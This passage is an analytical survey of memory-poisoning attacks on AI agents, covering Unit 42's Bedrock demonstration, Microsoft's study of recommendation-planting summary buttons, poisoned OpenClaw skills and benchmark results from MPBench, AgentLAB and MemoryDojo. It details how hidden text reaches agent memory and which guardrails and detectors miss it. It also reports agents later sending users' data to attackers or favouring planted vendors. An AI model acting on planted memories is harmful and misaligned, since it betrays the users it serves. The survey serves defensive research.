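The default prompt might also have prolonged the attack. It includes an instruction to record the assistant's actions in full, and it supplies earlier summaries as context. The summary of the booking session could therefore have listed the data transfer as an action the assistant had taken for the user. If so, the attacker's influence could outlast the retention period of the original entry. Unit 42 does not report whether this happened.

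### What one demonstration supports

Lu and Chen used one model, Amazon's Nova Premier v1, with AWS's default prompts for both summarising and live conversation. They did not enable Bedrock Guardrails, AWS's filtering service, and describe their configuration as minimally protected. They report neither a success rate nor the number of attempts, so the demonstration shows that the attack can work but not how often. Dash and colleagues later measured success rates for attacks through compaction, but in other agents.

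The attack also requires the user to accept a link from a stranger. This is likely enough with a travel assistant, since people routinely ask such tools to read pages they have just found. Unit 42's summary describes the attack as stealing the user's conversation history, but its example shows a slightly narrower outcome, in which the agent sends out booking information. Palo Alto Networks sells products that the article recommends as defences, which is a reason for some caution about the article's broader warnings, though not about the steps it documents.

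Unit 42 says it did not find a vulnerability in Bedrock. It attributes the problem to prompt injection, which can affect any agent that reads untrusted material, including documents, user-generated content and data from other companies' services. This is right about the summariser, because any current model could make the same mistake, but it is less convincing about what happened to the summary afterwards. AWS chose to save each summary without a check and to load it among the system instructions. Another service could choose differently, for instance by presenting memories to the model as notes of uncertain origin. That might help less than one would hope, since Ye and colleagues found that a text's style affects how models treat it more than its label does.

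### Amazon's reply

Unit 42 shared the work with Amazon before publication. Amazon welcomed it but replied that developers can easily reduce the risk with existing Bedrock features, and that Guardrails with its prompt-attack policy protects effectively. Unit 42 accepts that Guardrails and the default pre-processing prompt, an optional step in which a model judges whether a user's input is safe to process, can stop this particular attack. However, it attributes this claim to AWS and does not report rerunning the attack with the protections on.

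AWS's publications suggest that turning on these protections may not be enough. *Securing Amazon Bedrock Agents*, an undated post by four AWS employees, says an agent needs protection from indirect prompt injection in four places: the user's input, a tool's input, a tool's output and the agent's final answer. A guardrail attached to an agent covered only the user's input and the final answer. AWS's *Prompt injection security* describes the pre-processing prompt as a check on user input. The table applies these descriptions to Unit 42's attack.

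| Point in the attack | What passed through | Attached guardrail | Pre-processing prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message, first session | A request to read a link | Checks it | Checks it |
| Tool output, first session | The page with its hidden text | Does not | Does not |
| Final answer, first session | A normal answer about parks | Checks it | Does not |
| User's message, later session | A normal booking request | Checks it | Checks it |
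| Tool input, later session | Booking details on their way to the attacker | Does not | Does not |
| Final answer, later session | A normal reply about the booking | Checks it | Does not |

According to this account, both protections checked only the harmless parts of the attack. The table omits the summary because the post does not discuss it.

The post suggests that developers call Guardrails themselves from the code that runs each tool, to check a page before the agent reads it. They also have to mark the page as something to check. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* defines prompt attacks as a kind of user prompt, and when developers call a model directly, the filter ignores any text they have not tagged as user input. Amazon's reply is therefore plausible for a developer who does this extra work but doubtful for one who only attaches a guardrail to the agent.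 The post is undated, so the service may have worked differently when Amazon replied. Even a correctly placed filter could miss the hostile text, and neither company reports how reliably Guardrails detects it in a page like this one.

In a second Unit 42 study, *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, the researchers attacked a Bedrock application made up of several cooperating agents and confirmed that the prompt-attack guardrail stopped every attack. But the attacker was a legitimate user who typed the hostile text into the chat, which an attached guardrail checks, so the study does not supply the missing test.

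### What Amazon has changed since

Amazon has since moved the service into maintenance. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*, the service is now called Bedrock Agents Classic and closed to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing agents continue to run with no planned end date, and AWS still documents the same memory pipeline for them. AWS will add no new features and has frozen the list of models these agents can use, so a developer who wants a newer model with better resistance to injection will have to move to the successor, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore.

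AgentCore's managed version turns memory on by default, whereas developers had to turn it on themselves in the old service. The new service also extracts long-term memories in the background, so a user watching the chat would still not see a memory being written.

The available checks have improved. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026), from June, announced filtering at the gateway through which AgentCore agents can reach tools, models and other agents. Guardrails can now examine, outside the agent's own code, both what an agent sends to a tool and what comes back, which the attached guardrail missed. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026), from the day before, describes a way to run a prompt-attack check at any step of an agent's work. The check returns a score, and the developer decides whether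 to block, retry or continue.

AWS's guidance now covers the path that Unit 42 used. *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs* calls every write to memory "a trust decision" and warns developers against checking only what users type. Tool outputs and the summarising or merging of older records are listed as separate routes into memory that need the same checks. It recommends filtering material before it enters memory and again before the system consolidates it. *AGENTSEC08-BP01 Multi-layer input validation and prompt injection defense* adds that developers overlook retrieved web pages and documents more often than any other kind of input. *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* says that if only the model has filters around it, outside data can enter through tools unchecked. These pages are undated and don't mention Unit 42, so it is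 unclear from them whether the demonstration prompted the guidance.

Developers still have to add most of this themselves. AgentCore's built-in memory strategies filter personal data out of long-term records by default, but AWS says that customers must add their own protection against injection. AWS also tells developers to store the source, session and time of any input they set aside as suspicious, but on the same page it does not ask them to do so for entries that pass, which would include any successful attack.

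AWS's *Encrypt your Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory* names memory poisoning as a risk and says customers are responsible for preventing it. It compares this division of responsibility to SQL injection, where AWS supplies a secure database and customers write safe queries. The comparison is a little unfair to customers, because AWS's post on securing agents says that indirect prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, has no single remedy.

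*Inside the Agent Stack*, by the security research group Zenity Labs, demonstrates memory poisoning on AgentCore itself. In its scenario, an employee connects a hostile tool server to a gateway that many of the company's agents share, then leaves the company while the server stays connected. Weeks later, the former employee changes what the server returns, which plants instructions in the long-term memory of an agent on the company's public website. That agent then encrypts new sales leads with the attacker's key as it records them. The agent's shared memory was badly divided, so one poisoned entry could affect every user, whereas Lu and Chen's attack reached only one person because they had kept each user's memory separate. Zenity notes that AWS publishes guidelines for dividing memory but that AgentCore does not enforce them.

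## Companies that plant recommendations in assistants' memory

Researchers built the attacks on Amazon's services as demonstrations, but ordinary businesses have tried something simpler on real users. *Manipulating AI memory for profit* (Microsoft, February 2026) describes links that companies wrote to make AI assistants remember them favourably, which Microsoft calls AI recommendation poisoning. The study is good evidence that people outside security research are trying to write to assistants' memories, but it gives little indication of how often they succeed.

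### How the buttons work

Many websites now have a button labelled "Summarize with AI". The button links to an assistant such as Copilot, ChatGPT or Claude, and the link's address includes text that fills the assistant's input box. On an honest site, the text is a request to summarize the article. In the cases Microsoft collected, it also included an instruction to remember the company, for example as a trusted source to cite in future. The most aggressive versions included a full paragraph of advertising copy.

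Assistants are supposed to give a user's message more authority than a web page. The link puts the company's words into the user's message, so the assistant fails to separate the user from whoever wrote the link. Microsoft lists separating user instructions from outside content among its protections, but this helps little when the outside content arrives as a user instruction.

It is unclear from Microsoft's account whether users have to send the prompts themselves. Microsoft describes the prompts as running automatically after a click, but its illustration shows the text filling the input box. If users still have to send the message, they have a chance to read it first.

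Microsoft traced the practice to free, ready-made tools, including a software package called CiteMET. Their makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory". With these tools, a marketer can add such a button without knowing much about how assistants work, and may not think of it as an attack.

### What Microsoft counted

Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related web addresses from 60 days of email traffic. They found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products.

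These figures count different prompt wordings, whether each went out in one email or a million, so they don't show how many people received the links. Microsoft also doesn't say how many addresses it reviewed, so readers can't calculate a rate. The true number of companies is probably higher than 31, because the count misses website buttons whose links didn't also appear in an email.

Every prompt Microsoft found asked for a lasting effect, but this may be partly because of how Microsoft searched. Microsoft gives customers a query that searches links to assistants in their email for words such as "remember", "trusted" and "cite". It does not say whether its researchers searched the same way. If they did, they would have missed any prompt that promoted a company without using such words.

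OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, has an AI-generated summary that changes the number of companies to over 50. That figure seems to be the number of prompts.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) describe a much larger search, of web pages themselves, in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They examined 1.2 billion web addresses, mostly from an October 2025 crawl, and confirmed 15,387 instances of text written to redirect AI systems. Of these, 1,521 were attempts to manipulate reputations, including 542 demands to be cited as a source. All 542 came from two hosts, so far fewer organisations than instances were involved.

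Khodayari and colleagues identified six objectives, none of which was planting a lasting memory. However, they searched for 3,963 phrases typical of attempts to override a model's instructions, and a polite request to remember a website might not contain any of them. The study therefore can't show that such requests are rare.

The team also ran 5,200 trials on 13 models to test whether they would obey text injected into a page they were summarising. Compliance was highest, at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text, and was about 1% or less when the page kept its structure. These rates may not apply to the buttons, since a model has more reason to obey a request that appears to come from its user.

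### Attempts and successes

A planted recommendation works only if a user opens the link and lets the prompt run, the assistant saves the entry, a later session retrieves it, and the answer differs from what it would otherwise have been. Microsoft's count shows only that companies distributed the links. It doesn't show how many people clicked them, how many assistants saved an entry, or whether any real user later got a different answer.

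Microsoft shows a stored entry, but for a fictional website called productivityhub. This suggests that at least one popular assistant would save such a request, but does not establish that an assistant saved any of the 31 companies' prompts. To illustrate the effect on later answers, Microsoft tells an invented story about a finance chief who commits millions to a fictional cloud provider because of a forgotten click on a summary button. Microsoft adds that "This isn't a thought experiment", but its evidence for that is the attempts it observed.

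Microsoft also says that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier in Copilot. Some of the prompts presumably worked at some point, though Microsoft doesn't say which or how often. It has not published a direct test, which would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could open the real links in new accounts, check what each assistant had saved, and ask the same questions many times with and without the saved entry.

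Marketers have not shown that the buttons work either. Casey Markee, a consultant who advises food bloggers, writes in Search Engine Land's *AI buttons* that there is no evidence that they increase citations by AI systems at scale. Markee reports figures from one recipe site, Leite's Culinaria, which introduced AI summaries and buttons in June 2025, but these don't show whether anyone's assistant remembered the site. Visits from ChatGPT rose from 232 between November 2024 and March 2025 to 1,835 in the same months a year later. The summaries may have caused the increase, or more people may have been using ChatGPT to find recipes. Visitors used the buttons mainly for cooking help, with 5,416 clicks for ingredient substitutions and only 745 for summaries.

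### Bookmark or attack

Markee objects to calling all such buttons poisoning. In Markee's view, hidden instructions are deceptive, but a visible prompt that the user can edit or ignore is more like a bookmark. The buttons also affect only that user's assistant, not the underlying model or anyone else's results.

The argument is somewhat persuasive when the user reads the whole prompt and sends it anyway. But one of the examples Markee considers acceptable is a prompt to summarise a recipe and associate the site with expertise in that kind of cooking, which is very close to the wording Microsoft counted as poisoning. Whether such a prompt deceives anyone depends on what the user noticed before sending it, and neither Microsoft nor Markee has data on that. The comparison with a bookmark is also imperfect, because these entries record a judgement about the site's expertise that the user may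 never have made, rather than a wish to find the page again.

That judgement can also benefit people other than the company. Microsoft warns that an assistant told to trust a website may extend that trust to comments and forum posts on it. In Nadia's case, an entry that named the travel page as a reliable source could have led the assistant to give more weight to the anonymous comment about Canal House.

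### The same recommendation through a summary or a preference

Microsoft's examples mostly ask the assistant to write to memory directly. A reviewer who searched the transcript for the instruction behind an entry would find it in a user message, and might reasonably conclude that the user had asked for the entry. The reviewer would need the original link, or a record that the text came from a link, to learn that a company wrote the message.

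*MEMORY Wins All* (2026), a study of attacks through social media, distinguishes how biased content reaches the writer of a memory from how the writer is instructed to keep it. A summary button delivers both the content and the instruction in one message. With an automatic summary, the biased content could come from a web page and the instruction from the developer's own compaction prompt. The link would then contain nothing suspicious, and Microsoft's search for words like "remember" would miss the attack. The transcript would show a user asking about an article, much as in the Bedrock demonstration, and the summary might present the article's praise for a company as fact.

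An inferred preference would be even harder to judge. Suppose someone uses the summary button on the same financial blog several times, and the assistant concludes that they trust the blog. The conclusion might be right, and the assistant could reach it even if the blog's owner never asked it to remember anything. No single message would then explain the memory entry, so a reviewer would have to decide whether the person's behaviour justified it.

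ChatGPT adopted background synthesis in June 2026, after Microsoft's study. A conversation started by clicking a button is now part of the history from which ChatGPT may draw memories, even if the prompt didn't ask it to remember anything. Microsoft advises users to look through their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. This works better with a list of separate entries than with a summary page, which can leave things out.

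### Files that an agent loads every time

Some attacks change the instruction files that an agent loads whenever it runs, so they don't depend on what the model saves to memory. Files that a person or program writes directly are not derived memory, but their contents persist in the same way.

*From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026), by the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, describes a real example for OpenClaw, whose users can install add-ons called skills. A published skill named devinism is presented as an AI religion and a harmless demonstration of how ideas spread. Its installer adds reminders to two files that OpenClaw loads automatically, and they may remain after the user deletes the skill. An auditor who checked only the list of installed skills would miss them. VirusTotal does not report how many people installed the skill or whether it changed any agent's behaviour.

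Researchers who can read a skill may still disagree about whether it is malicious. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 OpenClaw skills, classified 49 as likely malicious, including one that it describes as poisoning agents' memory. VirusTotal examined what appears to be the same skill and thought its current content looked like an art project or social experiment. It still considered the design dangerous because the skill has the agent contact an outside server every four hours for new instructions. Harmless content could therefore be replaced with hostile content the day after an audit.

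Attackers can also reach such files by running code on a developer's computer. In May 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported on TrapDoor, a campaign that placed more than 34 malicious packages on three services from which programmers download code. The security company Socket said the campaign targeted developers in the cryptocurrency and AI communities. Code that runs with a developer's permissions can usually edit whatever the developer can, including the plain text files in which Claude Code keeps its memories. Checking what the model saves would not catch such an edit. Socket said the packages were meant to steal passwords, keys and other secrets, so TrapDoor is better evidence that attackers can reach these files than of what an agent would do with altered ones.

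### A scenario that sounds like an incident

In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, published by the security company Forcepoint, Faizan imagines a story much like Nadia's, but with an attacker. A travel assistant reads a page about flight disruption. Hidden text on the page names a fake company as the official emergency booking provider, and the assistant saves this as a fact. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends the fake company.

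Faizan supports the scenario with a short simulation and calls the example "a concept, not a full-fledged attack scenario". The simulation contains no language model. Its memory extractor looks for set phrases that also appear in the hostile page, and the simulated agent repeats whatever the extractor saved. The simulation illustrates the sequence of steps clearly, but its outcome was built into the program, so it provides no evidence about how a real assistant would respond.

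The proposed defence gives each new memory a risk score before the agent stores or uses it. An unknown website, an unfamiliar company or a conflict with an existing memory would raise the score. This could help with the travel page, but a summary button would get around part of it because the company's text would seem to come from the user. The simulated version is also crude enough to block ordinary memories. An unconfirmed note that a user prefers booking aisle seats would score 50 out of 100 under its rules, which is enough for the agent to reject it.

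News coverage made the scenario sound more like a discovery. TechRadar wrote in the headline of *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, from August 2026, that the trick lasts "for months", although the imagined gap was one month. The article calls the work a threat model, but it narrates the cancelled flight as a series of events. Its opening summary also says that researchers have already demonstrated memory poisoning against ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot. A hurried reader could easily conclude that someone had tested the travel attack on those products.

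### Later reports

News searches found no confirmed case, since Microsoft's study, of a planted memory changing what an assistant recommended to a real user. In July 2026, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported four attacks on agents within ten days. One involved poisoned memory, but research teams carried out all four. In November, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) still described memory poisoning as something researchers were warning about.

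The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that the attempts fail. Someone whose assistant favours a supplier sees an ordinary recommendation, which may be a good one, and has no reason to report it. The assistant's provider is better placed to investigate because it can match clicks on known links to saved memories and later answers.

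## OpenClaw and Hermes: how write rules affect poisoning

Microsoft could count attempts to plant memories, but not how many succeeded. A benchmark can measure both, because its designers supply the hostile text, inspect the store afterwards and check what the agent does in a later session. Dash and colleagues, who distinguished the four write channels, built the benchmark MPBench and ran it on two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, with the same language model. Hostile content reached memory about twice as often on Hermes as on OpenClaw, and once stored, it changed a later session nearly four times as often.

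### What MPBench tests

MPBench contains 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 benign ones. Each attack case has a task for the agent, outside material containing a hostile passage, the instruction the attacker wants in memory, and a related request for a later session. The tasks involve files, web pages, email, calendars, Slack messages, scripts and skills. The imagined attacker is an outsider who can't read or edit the memory, change the system prompt or pose as the user, and doesn't know which model the agent runs on.

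The agent first carries out the task. When the session ends, a second model compares the stored entries with the attacker's instruction and counts the write as a success if any entry means the same thing, even in different words. The write rate is the share of cases that succeed. The agent then receives the related request in a new session, and the second model decides whether the response reflects the planted instruction. MPBench calculates the rate of this later effect only from cases in which the write succeeded.

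Two of the six attack classes attempt a direct write to memory. An explicit command tells the agent to remember something, and a conditional command tells it to do so only after the user gives an ordinary reply such as "yes". Both work if the agent mistakes text in a document for an instruction from its user.

The other four classes target inferred writes. In a compaction attack, the attacker repeats a claim in different wording, because a summariser tends to treat repetition as a sign of importance. A plausible false fact is one that meets the agent's rule for what to save. If Nadia's anonymous commenter had been lying about Canal House, the comment would belong to this class. A false precedent is an invented record of a past task that supposedly went well, which the agent may copy on a similar task later. A poisoned skill is a learned procedure that includes a harmful step. This class applies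 only to Hermes and has 240 cases, while the others have 600 each.

Dash and colleagues class explicit commands, conditional commands and compaction attacks as strong-signal, and the other three as weak-signal.

### From a stored entry to a changed reply

The table shows results for both agents, run with their default prompts and memory settings on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Multiplying the write rate by the later-effect rate gives the share of all attempts that changed a later session.

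| Attack class | OpenClaw: write | OpenClaw: later effect | OpenClaw: end to end | Hermes: write | Hermes: later effect | Hermes: end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.25% | 44.23% | 8.1% | 42.67% | 86.33% | 36.8% |
| Conditional command | 67.89% | 13.79% | 9.4% | 76.00% | 92.76% | 70.5% |
| Compaction | 45.10% | 11.31% | 5.1% | 85.17% | 69.86% | 59.5% |
| Plausible false fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 0.5% | 64.50% | 42.12% | 27.2% |
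| False precedent | 31.67% | 11.72% | 3.7% | 73.33% | 35.45% | 26.0% |
| Poisoned skill | n/a | n/a | n/a | 58.33% | 61.67% | 36.0% |
| Average of classes | 34.25% | 17.40% | 5.3% | 66.67% | 64.70% | 42.7% |

Out of 100 compaction attacks on Hermes, about 85 put the claim into memory, and about 59 of those affected the later session (0.8517 × 0.6986 = 0.595). On OpenClaw, about 45 out of 100 reached memory, but only about five of those had a later effect (0.4510 × 0.1131 = 0.051).

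OpenClaw's more cautious saving explains only part of its advantage. Hermes stored the repeated claim 1.9 times as often as OpenClaw, and a stored claim was 6.2 times as likely to affect the later session on Hermes. An auditor who compared only the two stores would see about a twofold difference in risk, when the actual difference was almost twelvefold. For plausible false facts, saving mattered as much as later use. OpenClaw rarely stored such facts and rarely acted on those it did store, so the attack worked in about one in 200 attempts, compared with more than one in four on Hermes.

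Stored commands also had more effect than stored facts. On Hermes, both kinds of command changed the later session in over 85% of cases, while false facts and false precedents did so in about 35 to 42%. This is probably because a command specifies an action, whereas a fact matters only if the model considers it relevant and draws the attacker's conclusion from it. The result is somewhat reassuring about weak-signal attacks, but a success rate of about a quarter is still high for an attack that contains nothing obviously wrong.

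Strong-signal attacks on OpenClaw were more successful on average than weak-signal ones, as Dash and colleagues conclude, but explicit commands, the most blatant class, reached its memory less often than false precedents did. On Hermes, explicit commands had the lowest write rate of all six classes. The model may have learned to reject explicit commands in outside text. If so, a reviewer who searches documents for them will mainly find the attacks that were least likely to work.

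### Why Hermes was easier to poison

Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to Hermes's more permissive saving policy, its compaction threshold of only 2,200 characters, and its automatic loading of memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. They say OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent decides to call a search tool.

The point about automatic loading is well supported. According to Nous Research's *Persistent Memory*, Hermes keeps one file of notes and another about the user, and copies both into the system prompt when a session begins. The model then sees a planted entry whether or not it is relevant to the request, much as it does with the session summaries in Amazon's service.

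The point about compaction is more doubtful. Nous Research describes the 2,200 characters as a size limit on the notes file, and says that this memory does not compact itself. If a new entry would exceed the limit, the tool returns an error, and the agent has to shorten or remove older entries before trying again. A nearly full store therefore makes the model rewrite its notes, but it doesn't cause the system to summarise the conversation into memory. The documentation is newer than the tests, so the design may have changed in between. In any case, MPBench classifies a case by how the hostile passage is written and then checks only whether the content reached memory. The 85.17% shows that repeated claims got into Hermes's memory, but not that compaction put them there. They could also have been saved by the background review that Hermes runs after a turn to look for things worth keeping.

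OpenClaw's current behaviour is also more complicated than the explanation suggests. *Memory overview* states that a curated long-term memory file loads at the start of a session, while most of the agent's daily notes are retrieved only through search. Either OpenClaw has changed since the tests or the planted entries mostly went into the daily notes. MPBench's results cannot show which, because the benchmark measures later effects without separately recording retrieval. When a planted entry had no effect, OpenClaw may never have searched for it, or may have found it and disregarded it.

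Dash and colleagues compared two complete agents, so they can't say how much each design choice contributed. A cleaner test would change only one thing, such as giving OpenClaw the rule Hermes uses to save memories, or making Hermes search for its memories. They also argue that agents designed to write and retrieve more freely are "proportionally easier to poison", but two agents are too few to show that the relationship is proportional. MPBench also did not measure how much useful information either agent remembered, so the comparison shows the security disadvantage of Hermes's design but not what its users gain from it.

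### Weak points in inferred writes

Dash and colleagues list nine vulnerabilities: two in the model, two in the prompts and five in the surrounding software. An attack through a direct write must make the agent obey text it should only read. An attack through an inferred write can succeed even when the agent obeys only its developer, because the developer asked it to save things and left it to judge what qualifies.

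The saving rules leave much to the model's judgement. An earlier version of Nous Research's *Prompt Assembly* tells Hermes to "Save durable facts using the memory tool" and gives preferences, details of the environment and stable conventions as examples. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, which supplies an agent's default instructions, tells the agent to "Capture decisions, context, and things to remember." Neither rule addresses who supplied the fact. If Canal House does refund late cancellations, that is a durable fact worth remembering, but the rules give the model no reason to check whether the claim is true.

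Nous Research has since narrowed its rule. Its current *Prompt Assembly* reserves memory for "facts that apply to EVERY session regardless of task" and assigns task-specific lessons to skills. This would probably keep out the remark about Canal House, which matters only to someone booking a room in Leeds, but a false statement about how a company's staff always log in would still qualify. The rule limits what an entry can be about but not where it comes from, and it directs more material into skills, which control what the agent does more than memory does.

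Compaction prompts also typically ignore sources, and repetition makes this worse. A careful reader would discount a claim made three times in one document, since one author could have written all three. A summariser without source information may count them as three pieces of evidence. The summary would then state the claim once, without showing that it was kept only because it was repeated.

In the designs that Dash and colleagues describe, once the model decides to save an entry, it is stored without a check. Nous Research says that Hermes now scans entries before saving them, looking for known patterns of injection and data theft, and blocks any that contain invisible characters. Such a scan could catch a command but not an ordinary-looking falsehood. Users can also require their own approval for every save, including those from the background review. This setting is off by default, and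 the chat instead shows a generic notice that memory has been updated. Even with approval on, Nadia would have to judge whether to save a sentence about a hotel's refund policy that read like the agent's own finding.

A harmful step in a learned procedure may become harder to remove each time Hermes revises the skill, and later steps may come to depend on its output. This is a reasonable inference from the design, but MPBench did not test it. Each case had only one later session, so it could show that Hermes used a poisoned skill but not whether the skill became harder to remove with use.

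### Injection detectors miss ordinary-looking text

Dash and colleagues tested whether filters for prompt injection also protect memory. Many developers assume they do, since prompt injection and memory poisoning arrive in the same documents and messages. The study covered four detectors. PIGuard and CommandSans use small classifiers, DataFilter uses a language model with 8 billion parameters, and PromptArmor uses one with 70 billion. The team ran the detectors on attack cases and benign cases and counted how many of each they flagged.

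| Detector | Attacks flagged | Benign inputs flagged | Strong-signal attacks flagged | Weak-signal attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% | 28.86% | 10.74% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% | 68.33% | 28.34% |
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% | 84.44% | 42.50% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67% | 5.33% | 48.33% | 46.66% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00% | 8.67% | 72.78% | 43.33% |
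| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60% | 2.67% | 74.45% | 42.34% |

PromptArmor was the best of the unmodified detectors. It flagged 84.44% of attacks with explicit markers and 42.50% of those without, with few false alarms. DataFilter would do more harm than good here, because it flagged more than half of the harmless inputs and less than a quarter of the attacks.

The team then retrained or adapted three of the detectors with memory-poisoning data. They describe the benefit as slight, which is accurate for the overall detection rate but slightly understates the gains for two detectors. CommandSans's false alarms fell from 45% to under 9%, and PIGuard flagged more than twice as many weak-signal attacks as before. However, PIGuard also raised more false alarms and did slightly worse on the attacks it had previously been best at detecting. PromptArmor got worse overall.

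After these changes, all three detectors flagged between 42 and 47% of weak-signal attacks, although the largest model had about 800 times as many parameters as the smallest. This supports Dash and colleagues' argument that the task itself is difficult. A false statement about a refund policy can have the same form as a true one, so a detector can't distinguish them by the text alone and would need the hotel's actual policy. One round of retraining on one set of cases can't rule out a better detector. But even a better detector would have to infer where a statement came from, which the system could partly have recorded. Dash and colleagues therefore recommend moving the defence to the point where the agent writes to memory, with narrower saving rules and a record of each entry's source.

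The test measured whether a detector flagged an input, not how much the detector reduced what an agent stored. Protection in practice could be better or worse, depending on whether the agent tends to save the attacks that the detector misses.

### Results with other models and inputs

MPBench's two main limitations are that it tests only one model and how it delivers some of the hostile text. For email, Slack and web browsing, the benchmark placed the material beside the user's request instead of having the agent fetch it. It also labelled the material as external data and told the agent to treat it as untrusted. Real agents usually receive such material through a tool, often without such a clear warning.

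*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (Huang, Zhang and Jia, 2026) provides a check on both points, with tests of OpenClaw and Claude Code on three other models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3-Max. The user gave the agent a document and asked a question about it. A passage in the document, worded to sound like the user, asked the agent to remember a rule. In a new session, the user requested an ordinary office task, such as creating a calendar event, and the stored rule was supposed to make the agent share private details with the attacker.

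On OpenClaw, the write rate averaged 73.7%, roughly four times MPBench's figure for explicit commands. Plain text reached memory in 99.4% of trials, PDFs in 67.2% and images in 54.5%. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because plain text goes straight into the task, whereas the agent has to open a PDF or an image with a tool and may be more likely to treat the result as untrusted. The plain-text trials resemble Microsoft's summary buttons, where text from a stranger also arrived as part of the user's message.

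These results make it hard to predict how MPBench's rates would change in real use. MPBench placed text beside the user's request, which seems to make a write more likely, but also labeled that text as untrusted, which should make a write less likely. The figures are more useful for comparing the two agents under the same conditions than for estimating the risk to users of either one.

The choice of model may matter as much as the choice of agent. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the later-effect rate on OpenClaw was 30.8% with Qwen3-Max and 75.8% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This 45-point difference on one agent is nearly as large as the 47-point gap between the average rates for Hermes and OpenClaw in MPBench. *MemPoison* (2026), which attacked Hermes through its chat interface, also found that success varied with the model. OpenClaw's advantage might therefore shrink or grow with a model other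 than GPT-OSS-120B.

The comparison with Claude Code again shows that write rate alone is a poor guide to harm. Claude Code stored the planted rule 66.9% of the time, slightly less often than OpenClaw, but its average later-effect rate was much higher, at 81.7% against 55.5%. Huang and colleagues also tried a defence that added instructions to the prompt. It reduced writes in many settings but gave limited protection once the rule was in memory.

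### Planted preferences in AgentLAB

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a related attack on six models that newer ones have since replaced. Text hidden in emails, code comments or product descriptions entered an agent's memory as if it were the user's preference. When the agent later received a risky request that it would normally refuse, the planted preference made the request seem routine. The memory system had failed to separate what the user chose from what it inferred from someone else's text.

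The attack succeeded in 34.6% of cases with Llama 3.1, the most resistant model, and 67.3% with Gemini 3, the least resistant. Jiang and colleagues don't report a separate write rate, so these figures are most comparable to the end-to-end columns for MPBench. They probably overstate the effect of memory somewhat, because the main results don't include a run of the same requests with a clean memory, and a model might have accepted some of them anyway.

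AgentLAB also tested injections that tried to add a harmful task to the one in progress. Claude 4.5 resisted all of these, but memory poisoning succeeded against it in 38.8% of cases. With Qwen 3, a detector that examined incoming text cut the success rate of injected tasks from 93.1% to 6.9%, but reduced the rate for memory poisoning only from 48.0% to 41.2%. Good results against ordinary injection are therefore weak evidence that a model or filter keeps an agent's memory safe.

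### OpenClaw after the tests

OpenClaw has redesigned its memory since Dash and colleagues tested it. OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* describes labels, stored outside the text of each entry, that record whether the content came from the owner, the agent, an untrusted source or the system. Fixed code prevents the background process from promoting untrusted content to long-term memory, however often the agent has recalled it. That content stays in the daily notes, where an explicit search can still find it. OpenClaw's *Memory provenance plan* (2026), accepted in August, adds a record of the sessions each entry came from.

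MPBench's rates for OpenClaw therefore describe an older design. The new design addresses a gap that Dash and colleagues found in current agents, which lack a robust way to track where stored entries came from. Doing well in tests like theirs was not the only reason for the change. The OpenClaw project notes that poisoning benchmarks reward agents for retrieving less automatically and writing more conservatively, so an agent with no memory would get a perfect score.

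OpenClaw's *Provenance* warns that the labels do not prevent every poisoning attack, and that a tool with the necessary access can still write to the memory files directly. The untrusted label also depends on each tool declaring that its output came from the network. A tool that reads a local file makes no such declaration, so if a user downloads a hostile document and asks the agent to summarise it, the summary can enter memory as the agent's own work on the owner's behalf.

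## Five memory systems given the same poisoned input

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) came closer than MPBench to separating the effect of an agent's memory from the rest of its design. It tested the same agent with five memory systems in turn, placed hostile text in a single tool result, and let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks for up to 60 sessions. Four of the five systems stored the text almost every time. The share of later sessions in which the agent then did what the attacker wanted ranged from 7.76% to 21.02%.

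### One hostile text, then ordinary work

Each run is a series of everyday tasks in a simulated office workspace, travel service, bank or Slack account. For example, the agent might create a calendar event from some emails and then delete the largest file in a drive. Every task is a separate session with a fresh context window. Before each session, the memory system searches its store using the user's request, and the benchmark places the results in front of that request. After the session, the memory system receives a record of it, including the tool results, and processes the record in its own way.

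In the first session, the benchmark adds the attacker's text to the end of one tool result. The attacker has no further access and cannot change the system prompt, the user's requests or any later tool result. The attacker has a fixed goal in each setting. In the bank, it is a payment of $10 to a particular account. In the travel service, it is a favourable recommendation of one hotel, which is close to what happened to Nadia.

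After the first session, a language model judge checks the store for the hostile text. The write rate counts word-for-word copies, reworded versions and fragments. The retrieval rate is the share of later sessions in which the memory system returned any of these. The later-effect rate is the share of later sessions in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal. It excludes the first session because the agent's input already contains the hostile text then.

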